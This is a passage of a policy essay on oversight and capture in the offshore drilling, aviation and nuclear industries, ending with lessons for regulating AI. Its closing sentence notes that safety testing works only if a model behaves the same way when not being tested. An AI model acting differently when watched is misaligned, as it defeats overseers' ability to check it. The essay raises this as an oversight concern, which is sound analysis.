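The Interior Department broke up the agency, moving revenue collection to a separate office in 2010 and splitting leasing and safety between two new bureaus in 2011. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* explains that this was meant to keep one agency from both promoting and policing drilling. The commission had wanted a stronger safety agency, protected by law and led by an engineer with a fixed term, but Congress didn't create it.

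Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that, even after the split, the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced environmental rules. American waters have had no second spill on that scale, but such spills were also rare before the split.

An interior secretary had split the agency by order, so a later secretary could undo the split. The department announced a merger on 3 April 2026 (*Interior Department to merge offshore oil and gas regulatory agencies*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2026). *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order in July, creating the Marine Minerals Administration. The merger covers leasing and safety but leaves revenue collection separate, so it doesn't fully recreate the old agency.

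The department says the merger will improve coordination and keep every existing protection (Offshore, *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*). An energy lawyer says that people have discussed a merger ever since the split and that pressure from the oil industry isn't the reason for it (Holland & Knight, *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge*, 2026). Leading Democrats have asked Congress's auditors to investigate (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Capacity may be the more immediate worry. Northey and Stevenson's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (2026) reports that the two bureaus have lost scores of staff, while the merged agency faces budget cuts and a larger leasing programme.

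Britain made a similar separation that has lasted. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry recommended moving oversight of offshore safety out of the energy department. The national workplace-safety regulator took it over in 1991, and no government has since handed it back.

### Which safeguards held?

| Safeguard | What happened | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
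| Company staff certify designs for the FAA | Warnings about MCAS stayed inside Boeing | Continues, with stronger rules since 2020 |
| Government staff sign off each finished aircraft | Didn't catch the missing bolts | Handed back to Boeing in July |
| Separate power to ground aircraft abroad | China, the EU and Canada acted before the FAA | Continues |
| Separate accident investigator (NTSB) | Has criticised regulators openly, but only after accidents | Continues, though the president removed a member |
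| Japanese nuclear regulator outside the industry ministry | Has refused a restart | Continues, under political pressure |
| Mutual inspection of nuclear plants (INPO) | Plants heed it, with the NRC's power behind it | Continues |
| US nuclear regulator led by members of both parties | Public votes and dissents for 50 years | Weakened since 2025 |
| US offshore safety separated from leasing | No repeat disaster, but weaknesses remained | Reversed in July |

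Several American safeguards weakened within about a year of each other. Four of the changes came from one administration with one view of independent agencies: the dismissals at the NTSB and the NRC, the White House's review of rules, and the offshore merger. As evidence that safeguards generally wear away, they are closer to one observation than to four. The handover to Boeing is different, because the FAA based it on a comparison of results.

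Putting a safeguard in law helped less than one might expect. The offshore split had no statute behind it, and a secretary ended it with a signature. The NRC was set up by statute, but the president still changed how it makes rules and who sits on it.

### What these industries can't tell us about AI

Inquiries mostly study disasters, which makes it easy to blame whatever was present when one happened. Delegation was present in the MAX crashes, but also from 2010 to 2018, when one passenger was killed on US airlines. In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. If nearly every aircraft relies on delegation, nearly every crash will involve it, even if delegation does no harm. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar designs with more and less delegation, which no inquiry did.

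These industries also changed more slowly than AI. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 and the FAA approved it in 2017, while a leading AI developer may release several models in a single year. An eighteen-month accident investigation still helps make the thousands of similar aircraft in service safer, but a report on an AI model could arrive after the developer has withdrawn the model. A permanent AI investigator would need to focus on faults that carry over from one model to the next, such as weak monitoring or a poorly isolated test environment.

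People also agree on what counts as an air crash, a meltdown or an oil spill, and can count them, but AI has no accepted equivalent of deaths per 100 million passengers. Without one, a regulator can't easily show that its work has made anyone safer, and a captured regulator is harder to expose.

The overseers also understood the machines, or could have. Any aviation engineer who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could see the danger, and a Boeing designee did see it. The information didn't reach anyone free to act on it. Better channels for such warnings should help with AI too, but they won't be enough if nobody inside or outside the company can tell what a model will do.

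Regulators can test for dangerous failures more easily in AI than in the older industries. They can run a thousand copies of a model through the same dangerous situation in a sealed environment, with little expense or harm, whereas they can't crash an aircraft a thousand times to see how it fails. How much these tests reveal depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.
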